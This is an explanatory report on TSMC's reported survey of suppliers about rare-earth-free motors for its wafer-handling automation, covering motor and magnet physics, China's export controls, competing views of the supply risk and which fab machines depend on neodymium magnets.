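# TSMC's search for chip-factory equipment without Chinese rare-earth magnets

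## What TSMC asked its suppliers, and why motors contain rare-earth magnets

On 22 October 2026, Reuters reported that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) was looking for alternatives to rare-earth components in its factory equipment. TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It manufactures chips designed by other companies, such as Nvidia, and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Rare earths are a group of seventeen metallic elements, some of which are used in the strongest permanent magnets. Electric motors contain these magnets. China dominates the supply, and since April 2025 it has required licences to export certain rare earths and magnets.

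Reuters reported, citing three unnamed industry executives whom TSMC had briefed on its plans, that the company had "surveyed suppliers on using rare-earth-free motors in factory-automation equipment" (wording repeated in China Economic Review's *TSMC seeks alternative to rare earths*, 2026). This equipment carries, stores and loads silicon wafers as they move through the plant. One executive said TSMC was acting out of concern about possible supply disruptions from China. Two said the discussions were still at an early stage and had not led to any large-scale adoption of equipment without rare earths, according to *路透：台積電探尋稀土零組件替代方案 防中國管制衝擊* (2026), a Chinese version of the story by Taiwan's Central News Agency, published by Newtalk.

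The evidence for TSMC's motive is weaker than the evidence that it asked its suppliers. The opening paragraph of the Reuters text, as reproduced by Smith (2026) in *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say*, appears to attribute the aim of reducing the risk from Beijing's export controls to all three people. The timing makes this motive plausible, but further down the text attributes it to only one of them, who is unnamed.

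Accounts of TSMC's response differ. The Central News Agency version says the company had not yet replied to a request for comment. Radar Digital's *TSMC evaluates rare-earth-free motors in chip factories* (2026), published the same day, says TSMC declined to comment, as does AiSeek's *TSMC Explores Equipment Alternatives as Taiwan Targets 50 Percent Rare-Earth Self-Sufficiency* (2026), a machine-made summary from the next day. Reuters may have updated its story after TSMC answered, in which case "declined" is the later and better description. In both versions, TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the enquiry.

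On 28 October Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office, called the reports "inconsistent with the facts", according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026). In the remarks Global Times printed, Chen did not say which fact was wrong, and the office has no obvious way of knowing what TSMC asks its suppliers in private. The denial is therefore weak evidence against the story. There is also little independent evidence for the story, because the other news coverage of the enquiry relies on the same Reuters report and the same three people.

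### How the retellings widened the story

The story changed in two ways as other outlets repeated it, and both changes appear in the Tom's Hardware headline *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*.

The headline's phrase "chipmaking equipment" is broader than what the executives described. It normally includes process tools, the machines that print, etch or coat the wafer, whereas the executives spoke of factory automation, which is also what the article covers. Kitson (2026), in *TSMC wants to modify factory equipment to be less dependent on*, also uses a broader term, writing that TSMC is looking to take rare earths out of its "production machines". Fitting a new motor to a vehicle that carries wafers along a ceiling rail is a much smaller engineering task than fitting one to a machine that prints circuits.

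The other change is from "no rare earths" to "no Chinese magnets". EconoTimes' *TSMC Discusses Fab Motors That Avoid China-Sourced Rare Earths* (2026) has a variant of it, and Global Times likewise describes the reports as being about alternatives to mainland rare earths. But where a magnet comes from and what it contains are separate matters. Ore, refined metal and finished magnet can come from three different countries. There are also ferrite magnets, which are cheap, weaker magnets of iron oxide with strontium or barium, and which in their basic grades contain no rare earths wherever the factory stands. A few cases show how far the descriptions come apart:

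| What the motor contains | No Chinese magnet? | No Chinese rare earths? | No rare earths at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium magnet made in China from Chinese metal | No | No | No |
| Neodymium magnet made in Japan from Chinese metal | Yes | No | No |
| Neodymium magnet made in Japan from metal mined and refined outside China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Basic ferrite magnet made in China | No | Yes | Yes |
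| No permanent magnet | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The question Reuters described matches the right-hand column, the strictest of the three tests for rare earths. Nobody has reported whether TSMC would also accept the Japanese magnet in the third row. A buyer might prefer the strictest test because, with no rare earths in the motor, nobody has to trace where a supplier's supplier bought its metal. A buyer might also have in mind a wider set of Chinese rules, now suspended, that would have applied to some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. These reasons are inferred, and none of the three executives is on record as giving them.

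TrendForce's *From Rare Earth-Free Magnets to New Supply Chains*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, lists alternatives to conventional rare-earth magnets: magnets without rare earths (Niron Magnetics makes one from iron and nitrogen), motors without magnets, and magnets that use less of the scarce heavy rare earths but perform about as well. The last would not qualify as "rare-earth-free". AiSeek also blurs this distinction by describing TSMC as evaluating hardware that needs less rare-earth material, which is easier to ask for than hardware that needs none.

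By early November, the enquiry was also being reported as a demand. Newtalk's *(影)《晶爆新頭殼》台積電喊「無稀土馬達」 出手終結美中稀土戰？* (2026) said in its headline that TSMC was calling for rare-earth-free motors, and asked whether the company was stepping in to end the rare-earth war between the United States and China. The article cites only Reuters on TSMC's plans. A commentator on the accompanying programme said that TSMC, like Elon Musk, wanted to be rid of rare earths, but argued that nobody can exclude them completely.

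TSMC has previously imposed a formal requirement on equipment suppliers over cybersecurity. It promoted SEMI E187, an industry standard for the security of factory equipment, and in 2023 wrote it into its purchasing specifications, so that suppliers have to comply before any new equipment comes in, according to TSMC's *A Responsible Purchaser*. No one has reported a comparable requirement for motors. A survey of suppliers could be the first step towards one, or it could be a way for the purchasing department to find out what its options would cost.

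The executives did not identify the suppliers or say how many TSMC had approached. They also did not say which machines the company had in mind, or whether it was thinking of new factories or of replacing motors in existing ones. Radar Digital notes that no one has confirmed a timetable or any replacement of existing motors. It is also unclear whether "rare-earth-free" would apply only to an automated machine's main motors or also to other parts that can contain magnets, such as position sensors and brakes.

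### What the magnet does in the motor

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, which are thin discs, 30 centimetres across in a modern plant. Each wafer goes through many hundreds of processing steps over weeks or months. Between steps, it has to travel to the next machine, wait its turn, and be taken out of its carrier and placed in position. People shed particles that ruin chips, so machines driven by electric motors do nearly all of this work.

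All these motors rely on one effect. A wire that carries a current through a magnetic field feels a sideways push. For a straight wire at right angles to the field, the size of the push is

F = B × I × L

where F is the force in newtons, B the strength of the field in tesla, I the current in amperes and L the length of wire inside the field in metres. The formula needs two ingredients, a current and a field. In a permanent-magnet motor, the current in the copper coils makes one magnetic field and permanent magnets supply the other.

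In motors for precise work, the coils usually sit in a fixed outer ring and the magnets sit on the rotating shaft. Because the coils cannot move, the force between them and the magnets turns the shaft. A sensor measures the shaft's angle, and electronics switch the current from coil to coil so that the coils' magnetic field stays a fixed angle ahead of the magnets and keeps pulling them around. If the timing is right, the turning force is very nearly proportional to the current, so a controller can get 10% more force by supplying 10% more current. A linear motor has the same arrangement laid out flat and pushes a carriage along a track.

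The strength of the magnets enters through B. Suppose a linear motor has 100 lengths of wire in its field, each 10 centimetres long and each carrying 5 amperes. If strong magnets provide a field of 0.9 tesla, the force is 0.9 × 5 × 0.1 × 100, or 45 newtons, about the weight of a 4.6-kilogram load. Now put in magnets that provide a third of the field. The force drops to 15 newtons, and getting back to 45 takes 15 amperes instead of 5. The heat in the coils grows with the square of the current, so the same push now produces nine times the heat. The designer can accept that and cool the motor, or can make the motor bigger so that more wire sits in the field. (The numbers are for illustration, but a factor of about three is roughly what separates the two common kinds of magnet. A good neodymium magnet has a residual field of about 1.3 tesla, and a ferrite magnet has about 0.4.)

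Size depends on the magnets even more steeply. Engineers rate a magnet by its maximum energy product, a measure of how much useful field a given volume of it can maintain in the gap where the coils sit. For an ideal magnet this is

(BH)max = Br² / 4μ₀

where Br is the residual field and μ₀ is a constant of nature, the magnetic permeability of empty space. Because Br is squared, a threefold advantage in field becomes roughly a tenfold advantage in energy: about 340 kilojoules per cubic metre for the neodymium magnet and about 32 for the ferrite. To maintain the same field in the same gap, a designer would need something like ten times the volume of ferrite.

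That is the main reason neodymium magnets make a motor small. Small size also helps make a motor precise, because a light, narrow rotor speeds up and stops quickly, so a robot arm can reach its position without overshooting and then hold it against small disturbances. Producing less heat helps too. A steel part one metre long grows by about 12 micrometres for every degree it warms, so a hot motor can move the part it is supposed to keep in place. These advantages explain why designers chose neodymium, but a weaker magnet, or none, might still do a given job in a fab. Other types of motor can compensate in different ways, and many wafer-moving jobs may not need such a small or precise motor.

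### Neodymium, dysprosium and heat

The seventeen rare earths are scandium, yttrium and the fifteen elements from lanthanum to lutetium. Most are not especially rare in the earth's crust, where neodymium is about as common as copper. But they occur together and react almost identically, so isolating one takes many separation stages, often hundreds. The heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, are scarcer than the others.

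A neodymium magnet is an alloy whose basic crystal has two atoms of neodymium to fourteen of iron and one of boron, or about 27% neodymium and 72% iron by weight. The iron supplies most of the magnetism, and the neodymium makes the magnet hard to demagnetise, a property called coercivity. Some of neodymium's electrons form a lopsided cloud that fits into the crystal in a preferred direction, and they hold the magnetism of the neighbouring iron to that direction. Plain iron is also strongly magnetic, but it loses its alignment too easily to serve as a permanent magnet in a motor.

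Heat reduces a magnet's coercivity, its resistance to demagnetization. An ordinary neodymium magnet loses about 0.6% of its room-temperature coercivity for each degree Celsius it warms, so at 120 °C it has roughly 40% left. Under heavy load, a motor's coils can produce a field that opposes the magnets just when the motor is hottest. If that field partly demagnetizes a magnet, the magnet stays weaker after it cools, and the motor never regains its full force.

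The standard remedy is to replace some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, whose atoms hold their magnetic direction in the crystal much more firmly. Magnet makers sell basic grades for use up to about 80 °C and more resistant ones for 150 °C and above, and they have traditionally made the higher grades by adding a few per cent of dysprosium. This raises the cost and slightly weakens the magnet, because the magnetism of the dysprosium atoms points against that of the iron. Manufacturers have therefore learned to concentrate the dysprosium near the surfaces of the tiny grains that make up the magnet, where demagnetisation tends to begin. Samarium-cobalt magnets, the other rare-earth type, tolerate still higher temperatures, but they are weaker than the best neodymium magnets and usually cost more.

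So the licence rules of April 2025, which cover dysprosium, terbium and samarium but not neodymium, can affect two motors with rare-earth magnets quite differently. A motor that runs cool may need no heavy rare earths, while one that works hard in a tight housing may depend on them. No public account of the enquiry mentions which magnet grades are in TSMC's automation equipment, though this directly affects how exposed the company is.

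### Rare earths that never go near a magnet

Fabs also use rare earths as materials in the chipmaking process, and switching to motors without rare-earth magnets would not reduce that use.

Cerium oxide is a polishing agent. As a chip is built up in layers, its surface has to be flattened repeatedly. A machine does this by pressing the wafer against a rotating pad wet with a slurry of fine particles. Cerium oxide particles help remove silicon dioxide, the glass-like insulator in a chip, by bonding chemically with it. With suitable additives in the slurry, they remove silicon dioxide much faster than they remove silicon nitride, another common layer. Engineers can therefore put a nitride layer underneath the oxide to slow the polishing when it reaches the nitride.

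Yttrium oxide coatings protect the inside of etching machines. These machines carve patterns into wafers with a plasma, an electrically charged gas that often contains fluorine, and the plasma also attacks the chamber walls. Fluorine reacts with quartz to form a gas, so a quartz wall gradually disappears, but its reaction with yttrium oxide forms a solid fluoride that mostly stays in place, so coated parts last longer and shed fewer particles onto the wafers. The coating still wears, so the fab has to replace or recoat the part from time to time.

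A fab consumes slurry with every wafer it polishes and replaces coated parts on a maintenance schedule. But a magnet isn't used up and stays in its motor for years, so demand for magnets comes from new machines and repairs.

News coverage tends not to distinguish the rare earths used in chipmaking processes from those in the equipment. Wccftech's *tsmc claim rare earths supply chain is steady in the shorter term* says rare earths play a crucial role in polishing and in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. Polishing uses them in the process itself, while a lithography machine needs them for, among other things, the magnets in the motors that position the wafer. According to Wccftech, TSMC itself is not overly reliant on rare earths, but equipment makers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan are, so restrictions could hinder TSMC's expansion. If that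 is right, much of TSMC's exposure comes from machines that other firms design and build, and the reported enquiry about automation motors would cover only part of it.

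## Four views of the risk and of what to do about it

Since at least October 2025, people in industry and government have disagreed about how likely a rare-earth shortage is in chipmaking and how to prepare for one. Some think fabs are exposed and should eventually stop using motors that contain rare earths. Some expect little trouble for the next year or two. Others would keep the magnets and buy them outside China. The Chinese government says its controls pose no threat to civilian buyers.

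### Design the rare earths out

TSMC has not publicly argued for rare-earth-free motors, and only one of the three executives gave a reason for the company's enquiry. The full argument therefore has to come from other people's statements.

According to a Reuters story carried by Newtalk, a shortage of specialised parts could disrupt chip production and affect customers in smartphones, AI systems, data centres and defence. EconoTimes adds that without motor parts, it becomes harder to repair production equipment or add more. In October 2025, just after China announced its wider controls, the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes wrote that chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and equipment makers such as Applied Materials and ASML, faced a short-term risk of shortages of materials and magnetic components. None of these accounts quantifies the risk.

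A company could buy more spare motors or find a magnet maker in another country, but spares run out, and Beijing's rules can apply to magnets made elsewhere from Chinese metal. The October 2025 controls, now suspended, covered chip-related devices made outside China if their magnets contained certain Chinese rare earths, according to *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A motor with no rare earths avoids both problems, and most of the extra cost is upfront, in design and testing.

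Advocates of redesign do not have to believe that a cut-off is likely. Suppose that a redesign costs C, that a shortage would cost L, and that the redesign would prevent a share s of that loss. Then it pays for itself if the chance of a shortage over the life of the equipment is greater than

C / (s × L)

If a redesign costs $50 million and would prevent the whole $2 billion loss from a shortage, it is worth its cost when the probability of a shortage exceeds 2.5%. Both dollar figures are invented, because TSMC has published neither cost. If new automation motors would prevent only a quarter of the loss, because process tools with rare-earth magnets would still break down, the threshold rises to 10%. The argument for a redesign is therefore weaker if most of the exposure is in machines that the enquiry does not cover.

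The engineers who argue most openly for doing without rare earths work outside chipmaking. In March 2023 Colin Campbell, then head of powertrain engineering at Tesla, told investors that the company had designed its next drive unit to use a permanent-magnet motor without rare earths. He cited rising demand for the metals and the environmental and health risks of mining them. Niron Magnetics, whose iron-nitrogen magnet TrendForce lists among the alternatives, has built a business on the same idea, so it has an interest in promoting it. Tesla's example is only partly relevant to a fab, because a company that makes millions of motors can spread the cost of a redesign over far more units than a firm that makes wafer-carrying vehicles.

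### Expect little trouble for a year or two

Cliff Hou is a senior vice-president and co-chief operating officer of TSMC and chairs the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association. In October 2025, soon after China announced the wider controls, he said that TSMC had one to two years of rare-earth supplies and was not concerned about the direct short-term effect. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported his remarks, which Tom's Hardware relayed in *TSMC says China's rare-earth export restrictions will have limited short-term impact*. Hou was more worried about the longer term. If China stopped exports completely, TSMC would have to turn to suppliers in Australia and elsewhere, which would take time. Wccftech attributes the delay to the immature minerals industries in those places.

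Hou is well placed to know, though an executive in his position also has reason to reassure customers and investors. More importantly, he was speaking of rare earths in general, and a two-year supply of cerium oxide for polishing would not help fix a broken motor. It is unclear whether his estimate included spare motors or motor makers' stocks.

The estimate also doesn't set a deadline, because China did not stop exporting and stocks could be refilled. Without refilling, a supply of one to two years from October 2025 would run out between October 2026 and October 2027. The reports of TSMC's enquiry came out at the start of that period, but this timing is poor evidence that TSMC is running low.

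Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs published an initial assessment on 12 October 2025, three days after China announced its export curbs. Tam (2025), in *Taiwan Sees No Major Impact on Chips From China's Export Curbs*, reported for Bloomberg that the ministry expected no significant impact on chipmaking processes because they need different elements from the restricted ones. Blanchard (2025), in *Taiwan says doesn't need China for most of its rare earths needs*, reported for Reuters that most of the rare-earth materials used in Taiwan come from Europe, the United States and Japan. But Blanchard also quoted the ministry as saying that the impact on the chip industry "still requires further stocktaking and assessment".

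The ministry's point about elements may also be narrower than it sounds. According to The Deep Dive's *Is TSMC's Rare Earth Supply Really About To Run Out?* (2025), the comparison concerned the five newly controlled elements, which China added that October. Dysprosium and terbium, used in magnets, and yttrium, used in etching chambers, had needed licences since April.

The claim about Europe, the United States and Japan has a different weakness. On the day the ministry published its statement, Kristy Hsu, an economist who directs the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, warned that Taiwan relies on Japanese semi-finished products and components that often involve Chinese rare earths or refining (Focus Taiwan, *China's new rare earth export curbs could hit Taiwan hard*, 2025). Hsu and the ministry could both be right if Taiwan buys most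 of its materials from Japan and other friendly countries, and some of those suppliers buy theirs from China.

A commentary in DIGITIMES, *中國稀土管制升級 台灣慎防供應鏈失去彈性* (2026), argues that Taiwan should worry less about China suddenly stopping all exports than about licences, checks on end users, volatile prices and delivery times. On this account, parts would still arrive, but late and at prices that are hard to predict. A stockpile does not fully address this near-term problem.

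In the same month as Hou's statement, a post on X gave a far more alarming figure, claiming that TSMC had only 30 days of rare earths left and that its chairman, C. C. Wei, had confirmed this. The Deep Dive traced the claim to a press conference of China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which a year later denied the reports of TSMC's enquiry. A reporter there had asked a question citing unnamed foreign media, which said Wei had warned that the company's Arizona factory had enough for 30 days without supplies from mainland China. The post presented this third-hand remark about one factory as a confirmed fact about the whole company. The post's author admitted that no English-language media had reported the claim, and The Deep Dive noted that no official filing confirmed it.

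The rumoured thirty days would have ended around the third week of November 2025. No stoppage followed, but this is weak evidence against the rumour, because China suspended the October package that month and had never cut off supplies. The better reason to dismiss it is that nobody has produced the original statement, whereas Hou gave a figure at least twelve times as large under his own name.

### Keep the magnets and buy them elsewhere

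On this view, the problem is China's dominance of magnet production, not the magnets themselves. If a magnet maker elsewhere can supply the same grade in the same shape, the motor can stay the same, and the fab avoids much of the testing that a new type of motor would need. Price should be a minor obstacle for a chipmaker. In another illustrative example, a wafer-carrying vehicle contains two kilograms of magnets at $100 a kilogram. Tripling that price would add $400 to a machine that costs many thousands of dollars. A maker of cheap household appliances would find such an increase harder to absorb.

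Hsu, who warned of Taiwan's hidden dependence on China, said at an online Brookings Institution panel in June 2026 that she hoped more countries would work with Taiwan on a supply chain without China, according to TechNews's *反制中國稀土武器化，專家籲各國攜手台灣打造供應鏈* (2026). Taiwan would contribute refining technology developed by its Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-backed laboratory. AiSeek describes a planned pilot line that could meet half of Taiwan's demand for rare earths, with a target of three years. This goal covers rare earths in general, and another factory would still have to turn the refined metal into magnets.

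The emphasis on refining makes sense because China mined nearly 70% of the world's rare earths in 2024 but has nearly 90% of the refining capacity, according to Focus Taiwan, so ore from other countries often passes through a Chinese plant. *有礦無料？ 台加關鍵礦物的中游精煉與循環戰略* (2026), a DIGITIMES commentary on cooperation between Taiwan and Canada whose title begins "Ore but no material?", focuses on refining and recycling.

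Recyclers argue that they can move faster than miners. Cyclic Materials, which plans commercial plants in Canada and the United States, told S&P Global that mining takes too long and needs too much capital and too many permits, which makes recycling "one of the only near-term, scalable pathways" to regional supply. The company has an interest in making this case because it sells recycled rare earths, but the obstacles it lists for mining are real. The US government has also backed regional supply. In July 2025 its defence department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner that also makes magnets.

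When Hou spoke about doing without Chinese supplies, he talked about other sources, such as Australia, and is not reported to have mentioned new kinds of motor. TSMC's public position on the long term is therefore closer to buying rare earths elsewhere than to designing them out. A year later, however, it was reportedly asking its suppliers about designing them out.

### Beijing's case for the controls

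China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, defended the controls in October 2025. It said medium and heavy rare earths have important military uses, and that a responsible country regulates trade in such goods to protect peace and meet its non-proliferation obligations. "China's export controls are not export bans," the ministry said. It promised to approve every compliant civilian application, told businesses they had "no need to worry", and expected very little effect on supply chains. It had also told other governments about the controls in advance.

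The ministry accused the United States of a double standard. It said the American control list has more than 3,000 items and the Chinese list about 900. Washington also claims authority over some foreign products no matter how little controlled American content they contain. The comparison has some merit. Hsu, who does not defend the Chinese rules, told Focus Taiwan that their scope closely mirrors the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which the United States uses to control products made abroad with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in September 2020 because of that rule. But the number of items on a list is a poor measure of how much harm a control can do, because one material with a single dominant supplier can matter more than hundreds that are available anywhere.

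Chinese officials have often repeated the assurance about civilian orders. In remarks published by China's State Council in June 2025, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that licensing goods with both civilian and military uses followed international practice, and that China had already approved a certain number of applications. In October 2025 another spokesperson promised shorter reviews and said the controls did not target any particular country (China Daily, 2025). China has since restricted rare-earth exports to Japan to prevent what Xinhua's *China's position on safeguarding industrial, supply chains of critical minerals unchanged* (2026) calls Japan's "remilitarization".

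When a journalist asked on 4 December 2025 how many companies had received licences since late October, MOFCOM (2025) gave no number but said that the government had promptly approved all compliant civilian applications. Several European businesses had already said in a survey that the controls were affecting them or soon would, according to *Ministry: Rare earth export applications approved* (Wang, 2025). Two weeks after the journalist's question, MOFCOM said that it had also approved some general licences, which cover repeated shipments.

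This assurance is weak because the ministry decides which applications are "compliant". It can reject an application, or keep asking for more documents, and still truthfully say that it approves every compliant one. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how many firms applied, how many the ministry refused and how long the rest waited.

Officials have also given more than one purpose for the controls. Non-proliferation was the main one in October 2025. In August 2026, experts quoted in China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) spoke of safeguarding strategic resources. Responding to the reports about TSMC, Chen Binhua of the Taiwan Affairs Office said that the measures "regulate exports" rather than prohibit them and aim for sustainable use of such resources, according to Global Times. Chen added that the real danger to the chip industry came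 from those trying to suppress mainland technology companies. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reports that, a week before the TSMC story, the commerce ministry offered to keep easing licences for Europe and in return asked Europe to help resolve licence cases involving Chinese entities. Countries do bargain over such things, but if licences are part of the bargaining, a civilian buyer with perfect paperwork could still be affected by a dispute between governments.

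### How the views fit together

Hou's reassurance concerns the next year or two, while redesigning motors and finding new magnet makers are plans for later. Someone can therefore accept the reassurance and still want to start on a long-term remedy now. Stocks only need to last until the remedy is ready. Suppose a company has two years of supplies at its present rate of use and needs two years to design and test a new motor. If it expands and uses a third more than planned, the supplies will run out after 18 months, six months before the motor is ready.

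Beijing and Hou both expect production to continue in the near term, Beijing because it will grant licences and Hou because TSMC has supplies in hand. If Beijing is right, redesigning motors is largely a waste of money. But a buyer who believes the ministry's account of its present policy could still want protection, because the ministry can change that policy.

Designing rare earths out can make it harder to buy magnets elsewhere, because investors in new magnet plants want customers who will commit for years, and a chipmaker that plans to stop using the magnets is unlikely to do that. But a chipmaker can also combine the two approaches, using rare-earth-free motors in the less demanding machines and non-Chinese magnets in the rest, so that it needs fewer magnets. TSMC may be considering such a mix, given what Hou said in 2025 and what the executives described in 2026, but it has not said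 so.

The disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

1. **How exposed are fabs?** If few important machines need rare-earth magnets, or if spare parts would last for years, there is little reason to hurry.
2. **What do China's controls reach, and how does Beijing use them?** A record of quick approvals would support the ministry's assurances. Long delays, or licences that depend on political disputes, would support those who want to reduce their dependence.
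3. **Are other motors good enough?** Redesign makes sense only if motors without rare earths can match the speed, precision, size and cleanliness that a fab needs, at a bearable cost.
4. **How fast can magnet supply outside China grow?** If suitable magnets without Chinese rare earths become available within a couple of years, many buyers could leave their motors alone.

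## Which machines in a fab use the magnets, and when a shortage would be felt

A wafer spends its weeks in a fab inside a carrier, a sealed plastic box that holds up to 25 wafers and weighs about 8 kilograms when full. On its way through the plant, the carrier or the wafer inside it meets these machines:

| Machine | What its motors must do | Main makers | Rare-earth magnets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead vehicle | Drive along a ceiling rail, lower and raise the carrier | Murata Machinery, Daifuku | Likely |
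| Storage system | Lift carriers onto shelves and fetch them again | Murata Machinery, Daifuku | Likely in some motors |
| Loading robot | Take out one wafer at a time and place it accurately | Brooks, Rorze, Yaskawa | Likely |
| Lithography machine | Move the wafer very fast and stop it within nanometres | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Yes at ASML |
| Vacuum pump on an etching or coating tool | Spin at high speed for months without a stop | Edwards, Ebara, Shimadzu (pumps); Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research (tools) | Depends on the type |

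"Likely" marks an inference from how engineers usually build small, precise motors. The Reuters text that Smith reproduced describes rare-earth magnets as common in industrial equipment, including machinery in highly automated factories. That general description is true but doesn't show whether any particular vehicle or robot contains them.

### From the ceiling to the loading robot

An overhead vehicle hangs from a rail. One or more motors turn its wheels, and another unwinds a set of belts to lower a gripper several metres to the machine below. Lifting the carrier and gripper at one metre a second takes about 130 watts (13 × 9.8 × 1, assuming the gripper weighs 5 kilograms), less than a kitchen blender uses. Weight is a harder problem than power, because the vehicle carries its motors and has to accelerate and brake them on every trip. Strong magnets help make the motors lighter, and they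 help the vehicle stop in the right place without shaking the wafers.

Between steps, a carrier waits on a shelf beside the rail or in a stocker, a tall cabinet with a crane that travels between rows of shelves. The crane and its load are heavier than a vehicle's gripper, but the main motors can sit in a fixed base and move the crane through belts. The motors' weight therefore matters less, so there is less need for the strongest magnets.

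At the process tool, the vehicle sets the carrier on a load port, which opens the carrier's door, and a robot arm takes out a wafer. Many tools then pass the wafer through an airlock to a second robot that works in a vacuum. In a common design for vacuum robots, the coils stay in the air and pull on magnets behind a thin metal wall, so no shaft has to run through a seal that might leak. The wall widens the gap between the coils and magnets, which weakens the field, so a strong magnet is more useful here than in an ordinary robot.

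Chipmakers normally order vehicles and stockers directly from their manufacturers, but many loading robots come as part of a process tool. If TSMC's enquiry covers robots, some of its suppliers will have to ask their own suppliers the same question.

### Inside the process tools

Lithography machines have the best-documented magnets. Sterling and Vifflin (2025), in *ASML plays down Chinese tool stockpiling, impact of rare earth restrictions*, reported for Reuters that ASML needs rare-earth magnets in its machines. They did not say where, but the obvious place is the wafer stage, which holds the wafer and moves it under the light.

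According to ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics*, the stage moves two wafers at once so that the machine can measure one while it exposes the other. Since 2008, ASML has sold machines whose stages float on magnetic fields and accelerate at up to 5 g, or five times the acceleration of free fall. If the moving part has an assumed mass of 20 kilograms, that takes 980 newtons of force (20 × 5 × 9.8), compared with the 45 newtons produced by the small linear motor in the earlier example.

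Research prototypes suggest that the magnets in such stages are neodymium. *FleXstage* (2023) describes a levitated stage with magnets of N52, one of the strongest commercial grades of neodymium magnet. Engineers at Eindhoven University of Technology glued 385 neodymium magnets to the floating plate of another, according to Mikroniek (2009), a Dutch precision-engineering magazine. Both designs use a Halbach array, in which the direction of magnetisation turns from one magnet to the next, so that the fields add up on the side facing the coils and largely cancel on the other. *Modeling and Design Optimization of a Linear Motor with Halbach Array* (Mohammadi, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same arrangement in a lithography motor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

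A commercial stage may need more magnets than these two prototypes, in which the magnets move and the coils stay still. *Learning-based feedforward augmentation for steady state rejection of residual dynamics* (2021) presents this layout as an alternative to the one then in use, in which the coils move. With moving coils, the magnets have to cover the stage's whole area of travel. For example, a square metre of neodymium magnets one centimetre thick would weigh about 75 kilograms.

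Magnet weight is a poor guide to how exposed a machine is to China's licence rules, though. N52 is a grade for motors that stay cool, and such grades usually contain little or no dysprosium or terbium. If ASML uses a similar grade, much of the magnet material in its stages may fall outside the April 2025 controls.

Vacuum pumps contain far less magnet material but could be more exposed to a shortage. Etching and coating tools work at very low pressure, and many have turbomolecular pumps, in which blades spin tens of thousands of times a minute and knock gas molecules towards the exhaust. The motor is small and has trouble getting rid of its heat in a vacuum, which favours magnets made with heavy rare earths or samarium-cobalt. Some of the larger pumps that carry the gas away, often from the floor below, have permanent-magnet motors, while others have induction motors, which contain no permanent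 magnets. This is general engineering practice, and a fab would have to ask its pump makers about each model.

### Running, repairing and expanding a fab

A magnet shortage first affects the motor maker, then the company that builds the machine, and then the fab, with a delay at each step because each firm holds some stock. Motors that already work are not stopped by the shortage.

In 2025 the first two steps took about three months. China introduced its licence requirement in April. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *Dutch industry feels the pinch of China's rare earth export controls* that by mid-June the German machinery association VDMA was warning that rare earths no longer reached its members. By early July, Dutch companies were telling their own association that some components had become scarcer, although hardly any of them imported the metals themselves. These complaints show that a licence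 rule can quickly affect firms that don't buy rare earths directly, but they don't show that chip equipment was late, because the associations represent many kinds of manufacturer.

How soon a fab notices depends on what it wants the motors for. To keep running, it needs none. To make repairs, it needs one whenever a motor fails, and it can draw on its spares. To expand, it needs every motor in every new machine, and few companies keep that many on a shelf. The time until the shelf is empty is

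months = S / (F + D)

where S is the number of spare motors, F the number that fail each month, and D the number that go into new machines each month.

Suppose a fab has 1,000 overhead vehicles with four motors each, 3% of the motors fail each year, and the fab has 180 spares. These numbers are assumptions, because TSMC does not publish its own. At 120 failures a year, or 10 a month, the spares last 18 months. After that, 10 more vehicles stand idle each month. If all four motors are interchangeable, mechanics can reuse the three good ones from each idle vehicle, so the fab loses only one vehicle for every four failures, or 2.5 a month. Many repairs need no new magnets, since bearings and sensors wear out much sooner than magnets.

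Now suppose the same company is equipping a second fab with 300 vehicles over two years. That takes 1,200 motors, or 50 a month. If the new fab draws on the same 180 spares, they last 180 / (10 + 50), or three months. By then the new fab has motors for only 37 of its 300 vehicles, and the old one has no spares left. Well before that point, a sensible manager would reserve the spares for the fab that is earning money and let the new one open late. A shortage would therefore probably delay an expanding chipmaker's new fab long before it reduced existing production.

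### What the stated stocks cover

The evidence suggests that Cliff Hou's estimate of one to two years of rare-earth supplies does not cover motors. If it did, it would rule out most of these problems in the near term.

Reports of Hou's remarks don't make clear who holds the stock. The original article, Chen and Strom's *TSMC's Hou confident rare earth reserves stable in short term*, refers to "reserves" in its headline. Zuhair's Wccftech article, *TSMC Official Claim ‘Rare Earths’ Supply Chain Is Steady In The Shorter-Term*, quotes a DIGITIMES passage in which Hou says that "suppliers currently have sufficient inventory". Tom's Hardware attributed the one-to-two-year figure to TSMC itself, but added that the industry association Hou chairs expected no significant impact within the next couple of years. The figure may therefore be partly an industry forecast rather than a count of existing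 stock.

Whoever holds it, the stock is most likely materials used to make chips. TSMC's 2024 annual report listed its raw materials as wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases, and the slurry, pads and disks used in polishing, but not motors or magnets. It also described how the company monitors stocks along its supply chain, so Hou could well know how much slurry his suppliers have. He may know less about the stocks of a firm that makes motors for TSMC's vehicle supplier, because that firm is much further up the supply chain.

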